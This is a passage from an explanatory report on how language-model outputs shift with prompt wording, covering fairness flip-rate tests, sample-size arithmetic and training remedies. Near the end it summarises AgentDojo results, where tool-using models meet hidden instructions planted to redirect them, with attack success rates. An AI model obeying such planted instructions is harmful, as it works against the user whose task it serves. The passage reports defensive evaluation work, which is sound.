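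Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, applied this method to models that grade call-centre staff, where the people at risk are the workers rather than the models' users. Eighteen models read 3,000 real transcripts and answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the worker's name or manner of speaking, and counted how often the answer flipped.

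They also ran the original transcripts several times to see how often verdicts changed with no change to the text. The table compares the two rates for three models.

| Model | Flips after a change | Flips on repetition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% | 4.08 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% | 10.57 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% | 1.88 points |

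Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 look equally unfair in the first column. But random variation between repeated runs of the same prompt could explain most of DeepSeek-R1's flips, and it explains none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

Changing only a worker's name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0% of verdicts on average, and adding cultural or linguistic cues raised this to 9.7%, so a test that swaps only names may miss part of the problem. Notes from earlier coaching, such as "needs more empathy", had the largest effect, flipping 16.4% of verdicts.

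These results are unlikely to be due to edits that changed the meaning of the transcripts. A model checked that each edit kept the meaning, and human reviewers then confirmed this for 98% of the transcripts with added cues and at least 99.4% of the rest.

Accuracy did not reliably predict fairness. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini had similar accuracy (79.5% and 81.2%), but their flip rates were 10.9% and 6.3%. Telling models to be fair lowered the flip rate by 2.5 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 4.2 for Llama 4 Maverick, but did not lower it for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

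Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that flips beyond the rate seen when repeating the same prompt are systematic bias. That may go too far, because repetition is a weak baseline. In the experiments with dates, repeating a prompt gave identical answers, but changing the date flipped some of them. A new name might also flip answers simply because the text is different. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that plain paraphrases flipped answers nearly as often as swapping the gender in a prompt. A convincing test therefore needs a third version of each prompt, with an equally large change unrelated to identity.

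Subtracting a baseline can also hide a real difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time for one group and 60% of the time for another. If the tester runs each version once, the two results differ with probability

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%

Two runs of the first version differ 42% of the time, and two runs of the second differ 48%, an average of 45%. The flip rate between versions is only one point above this baseline, although one group's accuracy is ten points lower. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness tests for medical AI, points out that, in general, the excess is the square of the difference in probability between versions. DeepSeek-R1's small excess of 1.88 points could in principle come from a shift of almost 14 points in the chance of a "yes".

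Flip rates also don't show whether the changes help or hurt a group. If 50 verdicts change in a group's favour and 50 against it, the flip rate is the same as if all 100 went against it. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adds that a flip doesn't necessarily come from a stereotype, and that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness. A tester should therefore measure flips to judge consistency and compare the groups' scores to judge fairness.

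### The group gap and the worst-group score

A tester can report the worst-served group's score, called the worst-group score, alongside the group gap between the best-served and worst-served users. Suppose 90% of a company's customers write fluent English and 10% do not, and the company tests three models on both kinds of message.

| Model | Fluent writers | Less fluent writers | Average | Group gap | Worst-group score |
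|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 72% | 90.0% | 20 points | 72% |
| B | 88% | 86% | 87.8% | 2 points | 86% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70.0% | 0 points | 70% |

Model A has the highest average because it does best for the largest group. But it gets 28% of less fluent writers' questions wrong, twice as many as model B. Model C has no gap between groups but is the worst choice for everyone, so a company should never choose a model by that gap alone.

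The average also depends on the mix of customers. If less fluent writers made up more than about 22% of them, model B would have the higher average too. A public benchmark written in standard English effectively sets that share to zero.

Whether B is better depends partly on values. Switching from A to B lowers the score for fluent writers by four points and raises it for the others by 14. A company might accept that tradeoff for medical advice and reject it for film recommendations. Publishing each group's score lets people see the tradeoff.

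The lowest of many scores is likely to be low partly by chance, as was the lowest score among the dates of a year. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for everyone, and a tester compares 20 groups using a separate sample of 100 questions for each. The worst group would typically score about 84%, about 11 points below the best, even though the model treats all the groups equally. Giving every group the same questions removes much of this noise. A tester can also use half of the questions to identify the worst group and the other half to measure its score.

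### A test, step by step

A city council might want to know whether its chatbot answers questions about housing and benefits as well for residents who are still learning English as it does for fluent speakers. It could run a sound test as follows.

1. Collect real questions and write down the correct answer to each. Ask people who are learning English to put each question in their own words, and ask two fluent speakers to do the same. The two fluent versions show how much ordinary rewording matters. People should write all three, since generated personas may reflect stereotypes.

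2. Have reviewers check that every version contains the facts needed for the answer, before anyone sees the chatbot's replies. If one version fails, fix it or drop the question for all the groups. Record how many questions this removes, since the hard ones may be more likely to go. In the call-centre study, the automatic check rejected 20% of the changes involving ethnicity or religion, but almost none in most other categories.

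3. Use several writers for each group, so that one person's habits don't stand for everyone's. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) follows the same principle by using two names for each group, which separates the effect of a name from that of the group.

4. Test the system prompt that the council will really use, along with a few reworded versions of it. Each set of matching questions should get the same system prompt, including the same date. Trying every combination is expensive, so the council could assign one system prompt at random to each set. Kondrup and colleagues offer a smaller version of their test that similarly applies one randomly chosen change to each question.

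5. Run every prompt at least twice, in new conversations. Without repetition, the council can't tell a steady difference from a random one. Turning off random sampling doesn't remove this need, since the pain-management study cites variation of up to 15% in accuracy across runs of models that were supposed to be deterministic.

6. Hide the user's message from whoever marks the replies, and mark against the written answers. Model judges need extra care. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), some judges called a passage neutral, then called it biased after noise changed the text but not its meaning. People should therefore check a sample of the marks from each group.

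7. Report each group's score, the number of answers that changed in each direction, the worst-group score and the group gap. Give an interval for every difference between groups.

The intervals should treat the question as the unit, because ten versions of one question provide much less information than ten separate questions. Zhang and colleagues draw questions at random from their results, with replacement, and keep all the runs of each question together. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the middle 95% of the resulting values as the interval.

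The council should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Suppose it chooses two points. If the interval for the learners' loss runs from −1.1 to 1.7 points, the council can reasonably conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If it runs from −0.4 to 2.4, the test has neither found a difference nor ruled out an important one. The pain-management study uses such limits, called equivalence margins, and also reports the smallest effect its test could reliably detect.

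### How many questions

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference and on how many answers flip. For each question, count +1 if only the fluent version gets a correct answer, −1 if only the learner's version does, and 0 if the results match. The average of these numbers is the difference in score, d. If a share f of the results flip, the variance is f − d², so the standard error with n questions is

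√((f − d²)/n)

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (f − d²)/d²

For a difference of two percentage points when 10% of results flip, d is 0.02 and f is 0.10. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 1,950 questions. In a typical test of that size, 117 results would flip against the learners and 78 in their favour, a difference that is easily significant by McNemar's test.

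| Share of results that flip | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. With 100 questions (the size of StabilityBench's health and safety samples) and a 10% flip rate, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 8.5 points or more.

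The council needs far fewer questions if it pairs them. If it gave fluent speakers and learners separate sets of questions, and the chatbot scored 90% and 88%, the council would need about 3,800 questions per group to detect the difference.

Comparing several groups requires more questions, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With five comparisons, a simple remedy is to test each at the 1% level instead of 5%, which raises the number of questions needed from 1,950 to about 2,900. Each comparison needs that many, so a test that split 2,900 questions among five groups would be much too small.

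Repeated runs can replace some of the questions, but the chatbot then has to write more replies in total. Suppose 6 of the 10 percentage points in the flip rate come from randomness between runs. Averaging five runs of each version cuts that part to 1.2 points, so the variance falls from about 10% to 5.2%, and about 1,010 questions are enough. But this takes about 10,100 replies instead of 3,900. Once there are enough repeated runs to measure the noise, money is better spent on more questions if suitable ones are easy to find.

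### When the answer should change

A model should change its answer when a detail about the user matters to the task. Someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache should get a different answer if they mention that they are eight months pregnant, because the drug can harm the baby late in pregnancy. If models are scored by flip rate, the correct warning counts as a failure, and a model that ignores the pregnancy scores better.

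Testers can fix this by writing a separate correct answer for each version of the question. They can then compare how often the model answers each user correctly, even if the correct answers differ. For the council's chatbot, writing English as a learner should not change which benefits a resident can claim, but a stated income or immigration status might.

Some details about a user should change only how a model explains something. A user who writes in simple English may prefer short sentences, but should still get every important fact. Kondrup and colleagues' health test includes users who mention their insurance or appear to have little schooling, and good advice might reasonably take either into account. They also found that higher accuracy on HealthBench tended to go with harder-to-read answers. The council could therefore mark facts and clarity separately, and ask learners whether they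 understood the replies.

A model that adapts to its users may guess who someone is from their writing and then act on a stereotype. For example, it might simplify an answer for a surgeon who is learning English and leave out details the surgeon needs. Adapting to what users say about their needs is safer than adapting to what their spelling suggests about their background.

Other questions have more than one acceptable answer. Two pain treatments might both be medically sound, so a model would pass an accuracy test even if it always gave the stronger one to white patients and the weaker one to Black patients with the same symptoms. *Instability Floors* defines a flip rate for such cases. It includes only pairs in which clinicians consider both decisions acceptable, so any flip reflects a change in treatment rather than a medical error. If those flips mostly go one way, the model is treating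 the groups differently even though every decision looks reasonable.

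## Why a higher-scoring model can fall further

A higher-scoring model sometimes loses more than a weaker one, but not always. In Xu and colleagues' agent tests, for example, more capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their scores, though the link was weak. When a stronger model does fall further, the right remedy depends on the cause. The benchmark needs repair if a rewording spoiled some of its questions, whereas a model trained on only one prompt needs more varied training. The table lists five explanations, and more than one may apply to the same result.

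| Explanation | When a stronger model should lose more |
|---|---|
| More correct answers to lose | When a change spoils some questions (more points lost, but the same share of the above-chance score) |
| Memorised wording | On old, widely copied benchmarks, with most flips going from right to wrong |
| Close instruction-following | When a change adds, removes or resembles an instruction |
| Long outputs | On long answers, with flips in both directions |
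| Training under one prompt | When the prompt differs from the training prompt, especially in the answer format it asks for |

### Correct answers at risk, and familiar wording

When a rewording spoils some of the questions, a model loses points in proportion to how far it scored above chance, so a stronger model loses more. Kostić and colleagues' synonym test fits this explanation well, as does the second check Faghih and colleagues ran on their paraphrases.

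This arithmetic can't explain why a stronger model would lose a larger share of its above-chance score, or why models with similar scores lose different amounts. In Brittlebench, GPT-5 had a lower clean score than Claude Opus 4.5 but lost about twice as many points.

Memorised wording could explain why more answers went from right to wrong than the reverse when the MMLU exam was reworded, but not why several models had larger losses on the less familiar GPQA. Neither explanation covers the experiments with dates, which did not change the wording of any question.

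### Close instruction-following

Developers train models to act on instructions, including brief ones. A model that does this well may also act on a phrase the writer added without much thought. If so, phrases that look like instructions should have large effects, for better or worse, while typos should matter less.

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tested ten multimodal models, which answer questions about images and video as well as text. They kept each multiple-choice question fixed and tried 61 ways of asking for the answer, such as offering a $100 tip, threatening a penalty or requesting an explanation for a ten-year-old. They sorted these prompts into 15 categories and measured how much accuracy varied within each. The accuracy of the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, varied by more than the study's threshold in all 15. Most of the eight open models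 exceeded it in only six.

The sharpest contrast came from a prompt that told the model to act as a careless student who rushes and often makes mistakes. It halved the closed models' scores on average. On video questions, Gemini fell from 52.2% to 19.6% and GPT-4o from 59.0% to 45.0%, while InternVL2.5-38B, the largest open model, barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.5%. It would be odd to call InternVL more robust, since the closed models followed the prompt and InternVL largely ignored it.

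Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that closed models react more strongly because they have had more instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. Misspellings and stray punctuation in the request had little effect on the closed models, which supports this explanation. But the researchers couldn't inspect how the companies had trained these models, so it is still a guess.

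The study also doesn't show that higher-scoring models are more sensitive. With the simplest prompt, the open model InternVL2.5-38B had the highest score on all three benchmarks. Most of the other prompts raised the closed models' scores, so much of their variation was improvement. Some small open models also lost many points when the prompt changed. A warning about penalties for mistakes lowered InternVL2.5-1B's score on the video questions from 60.6% to 37.0%. The researchers left drops of this size out of each prompt's average effect for the open models but kept the careless-student drop for the closed ones.

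*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tests instruction tuning more directly by comparing base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On the ARC science exam, almost all the tuned versions were less sensitive to the template around the question. Smaller models were more sensitive than larger ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were generally more sensitive than models in the same family that use all their parameters.

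Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to make models more sensitive in general, although Gemma 4 12B's worst losses grew after it was trained as an assistant. It may make a model less sensitive to a prompt's layout and more sensitive to its instructions, which would reconcile these results with Promptception's.

Some of the system prompt experiments fit this explanation. Gemini-3-Pro lost the most when Jia and colleagues removed the task instructions, and Claude Code got worse when Anthropic told it to be brief. But close instruction-following is a poor explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's variation across dates or GPT-5's loss from extra spaces around punctuation, because neither change adds an instruction.

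*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the phrasing of a prompt and the order of its examples. Later models often need no examples, but they can still react to the requested output format, the tools available and unstated assumptions about what counts as a good answer.

### Training under one prompt

If a developer fine-tunes a model with a single prompt, the model's new skill may depend on that prompt. The model would then score well with that prompt and much worse with any other.

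Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe an extreme case from PayPal. Their system reads documents about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for this work and tested it on 11 real cases with known outcomes. With their app's prompt, the model chose the right action in eight of them (73%). With a generic prompt, it scored 0%.

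The researchers ran the same test on the original Qwen3-32B and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Of the three models, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored highest with the app's prompt and lowest with the generic one, so its score dropped the most.

Much of the fall came from answers in the wrong format. With the generic prompt, the models recommended actions such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which were not among the five accepted actions. A person would probably accept "delay_release" as "delay", but the scoring program did not. The original Qwen3-32B also lost accuracy, so training on one prompt was not the whole cause, though it made the problem worse.

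In a second experiment, Khedar and colleagues tested models on 50 cases with the app's prompt, then added a passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | App's prompt | With definitions added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% | 24 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% | 28 points |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% | 16 points |

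Without the definitions, the fine-tuned Qwen model did significantly better than all three frontier models. With them, the differences were no longer significant. (Claude Opus 4.8 had also helped the researchers decide the correct answers, which might favour the Claude models.)

If a tester started with the longer prompt and deleted the definitions, the frontier models' scores would fall furthest. But deleting the definitions changes the prompt's meaning, because the models needed them to interpret the five actions. The frontier models would lose more because they had gained more from clear instructions.

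General-purpose models learn from a wide variety of prompts, so problems from training under a single prompt are more likely in specialised products than in the main commercial chatbots.

### Long outputs

If long answers magnify small early differences, written solutions should vary more than single-letter answers, with some changing from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Written solutions did vary more in the experiments with dates, although random sampling may have contributed. Typos also lowered GPT-5.4's score more when it reasoned at length.

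In other tests, however, reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses from damaged text and made GPT-4.1 much steadier. The models Shimgekar and colleagues tested were also less affected by an added word when they could answer freely. A mistake can spread further in a long answer, but the model also has a chance to correct a misreading.

This explanation applies to stronger models only when they write more than weaker ones. A tester can check it by giving both the same limit on reasoning and answer length.

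### The Taylor account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyze mathematically how a change in wording affects a language model's output. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Two wordings of a question produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. Let p(h) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer as its next token when its hidden state is h.

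A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve near one point with a straight line. Applied here, it gives

log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, which measures how steeply the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot means that each number's change is multiplied by its slope and the results are added up. This sum can't exceed the length of g times the distance between the two states, so

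|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.02 and the states are 50 apart. The log-probability can then change by at most 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about 2.7. The actual change can be smaller, and if the hidden state moves in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, the probability stays the same however far it moves.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small models, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states for two versions of the same question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but too little to stop the ceiling from rising. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, and contrast this with an image classifier, which mostly brought pictures of the same kind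 of object closer together as it processed them.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier's states were rescaled to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language models' states were not rescaled this way, or a distance of 70 would be impossible. Some of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. The straight-line approximation is also least reliable when the two states are far apart.

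To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, the researchers copied the hidden state from one version of a prompt into the model's processing of another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without copying, a factor of about 12. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, when they copied it three-quarters of the way through. The other models showed the same pattern. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through these states, but we would expect copying one run's state into another to make their outputs more alike. The test doesn't explain why the states differed.

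Part of the measured sensitivity may come from the templates. Some ended with "Answer:", which makes a letter more likely as the next token. Others ended after the last option, which can cause the problem described earlier for log-likelihood scoring.

The account does help explain why some changes do more harm than others. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, then by synonyms. In Brittlebench, word-level changes such as typos also generally did more damage than paraphrases.

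It gives no general reason for larger models to be more sensitive. A larger model could have a smaller gradient, a greater distance between states, or both. If anything, models that are confident and correct should be less sensitive. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score. If the correct answer has probability p, a small change in its raw score changes its log-probability by 1 − p times as much. This factor is 0.05 when p is 95% and 0.59 when p is 41%, so the same change in raw score has about twelve times the effect on the log-probability of the less certain answer. In the experiments with dates, answers changed mainly on questions where the model was unsure.

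Liu and Chu's direct evidence on size is limited. In two of the four model families, Qwen and Llama, the smaller models were more sensitive to a synonym in the second half of the template than in the first. The largest Qwen model was more sensitive to one in the first half, and the larger Llama model was about equally sensitive to both. System prompts come first, so this shift could mean that larger models are more sensitive to them, but the older GPT-2 and Pythia families did not show it, and the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters.

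### Training on many wordings

A stronger way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the sensitivity goes away. Sadrieh tested training under one prompt as a cause this way, using Llama and Qwen base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained some versions with one template for each of 48 datasets and others with several templates per dataset, then tested them on 11 datasets with task types absent from training.

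Models trained on a single template usually had the lowest accuracy and varied the most between wordings. Qwen3 8B's average score differed by 8.4 points depending on whether it was trained on the first or third template. Training on all the templates, mixed in random order, raised the four models' average scores by 1.4 to 4.1 points over single-template training, but it didn't reliably make the answers to each question more consistent.

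One reason may be that different wordings conflict during training. Each training example produces a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, gradients from different wordings pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's main remedy, Prompt-TIES, ignores the smallest adjustments. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total, and averages only those. For example, if three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −1, an ordinary average gives about +1.3, while Prompt-TIES drops the −1 and gives +2.5.

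On the two smallest models, this method and a similar one roughly halved the variation between wordings. Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy, but Qwen3 0.6B became more accurate. The methods also need more memory, because they store a separate gradient for each wording. Steadier answers aren't always better, since one of the six questions that Sadrieh checked by hand got the same wrong answer under every template after Prompt-TIES training.

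The advantage disappeared on the two 8B models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so either LoRA or the models' size could be responsible. The larger models were already much steadier than the small ones under every training method, which is further evidence against sensitivity growing with scale.

Another of Sadrieh's experiments tests the Taylor account. If distant hidden states cause sensitivity, bringing them together during training should reduce it. Sadrieh trained the two smallest models to produce similar hidden states at the end of the prompt for different wordings of the same question, while keeping the hidden states for different questions apart. The hidden states changed as intended, but the answers became no more consistent across wordings. Qwen3 0.6B also scored 4.4 points lower than with the usual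 version of this method, which compares hidden states at the end of the answer. Closer hidden states may accompany robustness without being enough to produce it.

### Calibration and other remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies for sensitivity to formatting on eight small models and 52 tasks. For each remedy, the table shows how many models had a significantly smaller gap between their best and worst formats than they had with ordinary prompts containing two solved examples.

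| Remedy | How it works | Models improved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects for options that the model favours across many questions | 6 of 8 | Performance suffers if one answer is much more common than the rest |
| Template ensembles | Averages each option's probability over several formats | 4 of 8 | Lower accuracy, and one run for each format |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on examples laid out in different ways | 1 of 8 | Needs suitable training data |

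Batch calibration also raised accuracy on all eight models and added almost no computing time. The accuracy gain suggests that a new format often biases a model towards certain options without removing its ability to identify the right answer. If a format makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to every question, calibration measures the average tendency towards "yes" over a batch of questions and subtracts it. But if "yes" is the right answer to 90% of them, calibration also subtracts part of a tendency that was correct.

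It also needs the probability of each option, which companies don't always provide for closed models. The alternative for those models is the majority vote over several formats that made results from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 more stable, though it requires extra runs.

Fine-tuning on varied formats gave the highest accuracy but rarely made models less sensitive. When the training data came from a different source, accuracy fell below that of ordinary prompting. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers made the results worse. Sadrieh's version of this penalty was the best method on Llama 3.1 8B, but it did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models.

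These results make it less likely that training under one prompt fully explains why a higher-scoring model can fall further. Training on more wordings often makes a model more accurate, but its individual answers can still change with the prompt's format.

### Training models to follow system prompts

Other researchers have tried to make models respond more to the system prompt. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real chatbots. They searched these for guardrails, which are rules that a response clearly either follows or breaks, such as "answer only in English". For each prompt, they then generated about ten user messages, half of which conflicted with its rules.

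One of their test prompts sets up an assistant that writes sales emails and must refuse other work. The user can't cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for an email to Tim Cook, Apple's CEO. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email, while GPT-4o said it could help only with sales.

Fine-tuning on good responses to realistic prompts helped modestly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of good and bad responses, often helped much more. Trained with both methods, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on all of the researchers' benchmarks.

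They checked for side effects with AgentDojo, a test in which the model uses tools to complete a user's task and encounters hidden instructions to do something else.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | User's task completed | Hidden attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on good responses | 31.8% | 0.9% |
| With DPO added | 28.2% | 0.0% |

Both trained versions did better than the original. DPO seems to trade a little usefulness for more security, but the difference in completed tasks is small enough to be due to chance.

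More capable models do not always follow system prompts better. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, did worse than the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on every benchmark. Mu and colleagues report that R1's published chat template places the system prompt before the conversation without marking it as special, and they infer that following system prompts was not a priority for DeepSeek. OpenAI's o3-mini, by contrast, did substantially better than GPT-4o, mostly at finding the relevant rule in a long conversation rather than at resolving conflicts between rules and users.

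A model with this training should change its behaviour more when someone edits the rules in its system prompt. A simple robustness test might count that as a weakness, even though the developer wanted it. Mu and colleagues didn't test whether the training also made models react more to accidental details, such as a date or an odd phrase. Doing so would test the instruction-following explanation much more directly than comparing open and closed models.

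Even strong models have trouble following many rules at once. As the researchers increased the number of simple rules in an adventure game's system prompt from one to 20, the success rates of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell towards zero. Real system prompts in their collection contained about five rules on average. When a longer system prompt lowers a model's score, the number of instructions may therefore matter more than their exact wording.

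### When a steady answer is wrong

A model can also respond too little to a change in wording. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. In one experiment, they changed a word to reverse part of the task, such as "max" to "min", so a correct program for the new problem should usually fail the original problem's tests.

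Only 54% of the programs failed those tests. The rest still solved the original problem, as if the model had overlooked the change. The 54% figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, since programs can also fail through ordinary mistakes, and the models had failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems.

Versions of the models that reason before answering were no more likely to detect the change. In another experiment, the researchers replaced common words with obscure technical terms, and the reasoning versions returned to the original solution slightly more often than the other versions.

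The name of the function that the model had to write was a strong cue. When the researchers replaced it with the neutral name "solved", the share of programs that still passed the old tests after a reversed word fell from 46% to 34%. With the original name in place, models could often solve a problem after much of its description had gone. The researchers deleted a tenth of the remaining text at each of ten steps, and on average 85% of the programs still passed. (This procedure would leave about 35% of the text, although the paper describes the final loss as 90%.)

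LeetCode problems are widely available online, so the models may well have seen many of them in training. If so, memorisation made the models less sensitive to wording, the opposite of its suspected effect on the reworded MMLU exam. The effect may depend on whether the prompt still contains enough familiar cues to trigger the remembered answer.

A failure to adapt is not always a clear mistake, because the original function name can contradict the edited description, and several edits in a row can make the problem confusing. A programmer might reasonably suspect a typo, but a good one would ask about it.

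Ismailov and Asanova recommend testing for both kinds of error. Suppose model X keeps 98% of its correct answers after typos but adapts to only 54% of reversed instructions, while model Y keeps 94% and adapts to 90%. X would look more robust in a test that used only typos, but Y would be safer for anyone who gives unusual instructions.
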